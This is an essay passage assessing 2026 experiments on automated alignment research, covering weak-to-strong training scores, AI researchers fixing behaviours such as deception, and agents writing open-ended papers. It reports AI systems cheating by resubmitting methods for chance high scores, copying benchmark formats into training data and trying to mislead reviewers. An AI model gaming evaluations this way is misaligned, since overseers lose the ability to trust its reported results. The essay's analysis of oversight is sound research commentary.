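Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Some research tasks are vague and hard for people to judge. If developers train an AI system on feedback that is systematically wrong about such tasks, the system will learn to make the same errors, and human reviewers are unlikely to catch them. AI-produced research that has passed review could therefore contain more errors than comparable human research. The problem gets worse when AI systems also design the measures of whether their research has succeeded.

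The first large experiments avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks with a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one in which the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, as a stand-in for people overseeing a smarter system. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours.

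The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on coding (0.47), and the second-best method made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training systems. Some copies also cheated. One told the strong model to ignore the teacher and choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluating ideas instead of producing them.

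A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could test an idea by training a model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

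The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks and gave it an overall score of zero if the result on any of them failed to improve. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden, and on all ten behaviours the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark too.

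For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The AI systems surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favoured the AI systems, because the people couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The AI result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods are scored with some random error, the best one will appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it is. The results on the hidden benchmark and on larger models show that the improvement wasn't all luck, but they don't give a fair estimate of how far ahead of people the AI systems were.

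The study gives strong evidence that AI systems can find good methods when somebody has already built the check. It gives little evidence about Leike's claim, because nobody had to judge whether a piece of research was sound. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determined whether a fix worked. The later version drops that phrase and calls the evaluations proxies. Language models grade some of the benchmarks, so the scores depend partly on judgement. Methods that the AI systems developed against a single benchmark didn't work well elsewhere, so the breadth of the check mattered too.

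Of the 1,601 methods the AI systems proposed, the researchers flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, a system resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, a system copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was the method the researchers reported. But the 2.4% includes only the cases they caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed the suspected cases, was the same model that had done the research. The paper also notes that the systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

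Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

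Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they gave up their best ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

The agents could also have AI systems review their drafts. One of these reviewers, a separate copy that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts, which supports Leike's view that AI critics can help. But it listed them next to minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave too much weight to its opinion.

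Kirgis and colleagues see signs that AI systems are better at judging research than at producing it, but they say they can't tell how accurate the reviewer is. Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. In the formula for accepted behaviours, f looks low, but the experiment provides no information about s, the share of good papers that pass.

Human review isn't a reliable standard either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. NeurIPS also doesn't require reviewers to verify every line, so a subtle error could get past both committees.

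The people who graded the agents' papers may have been biased towards their own approach, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. But they were much better placed than ordinary reviewers, because they had spent months researching the same questions themselves. An overseer won't have that advantage when an AI system works on a problem that no person has solved.

Leike's test with planted flaws could show how well people and AI systems evaluate alignment research. Researchers would take sound papers, make copies with subtle errors, and measure how often reviewers accept each kind. The planted errors might be easier to find than real ones, as with violations planted in a whole system.
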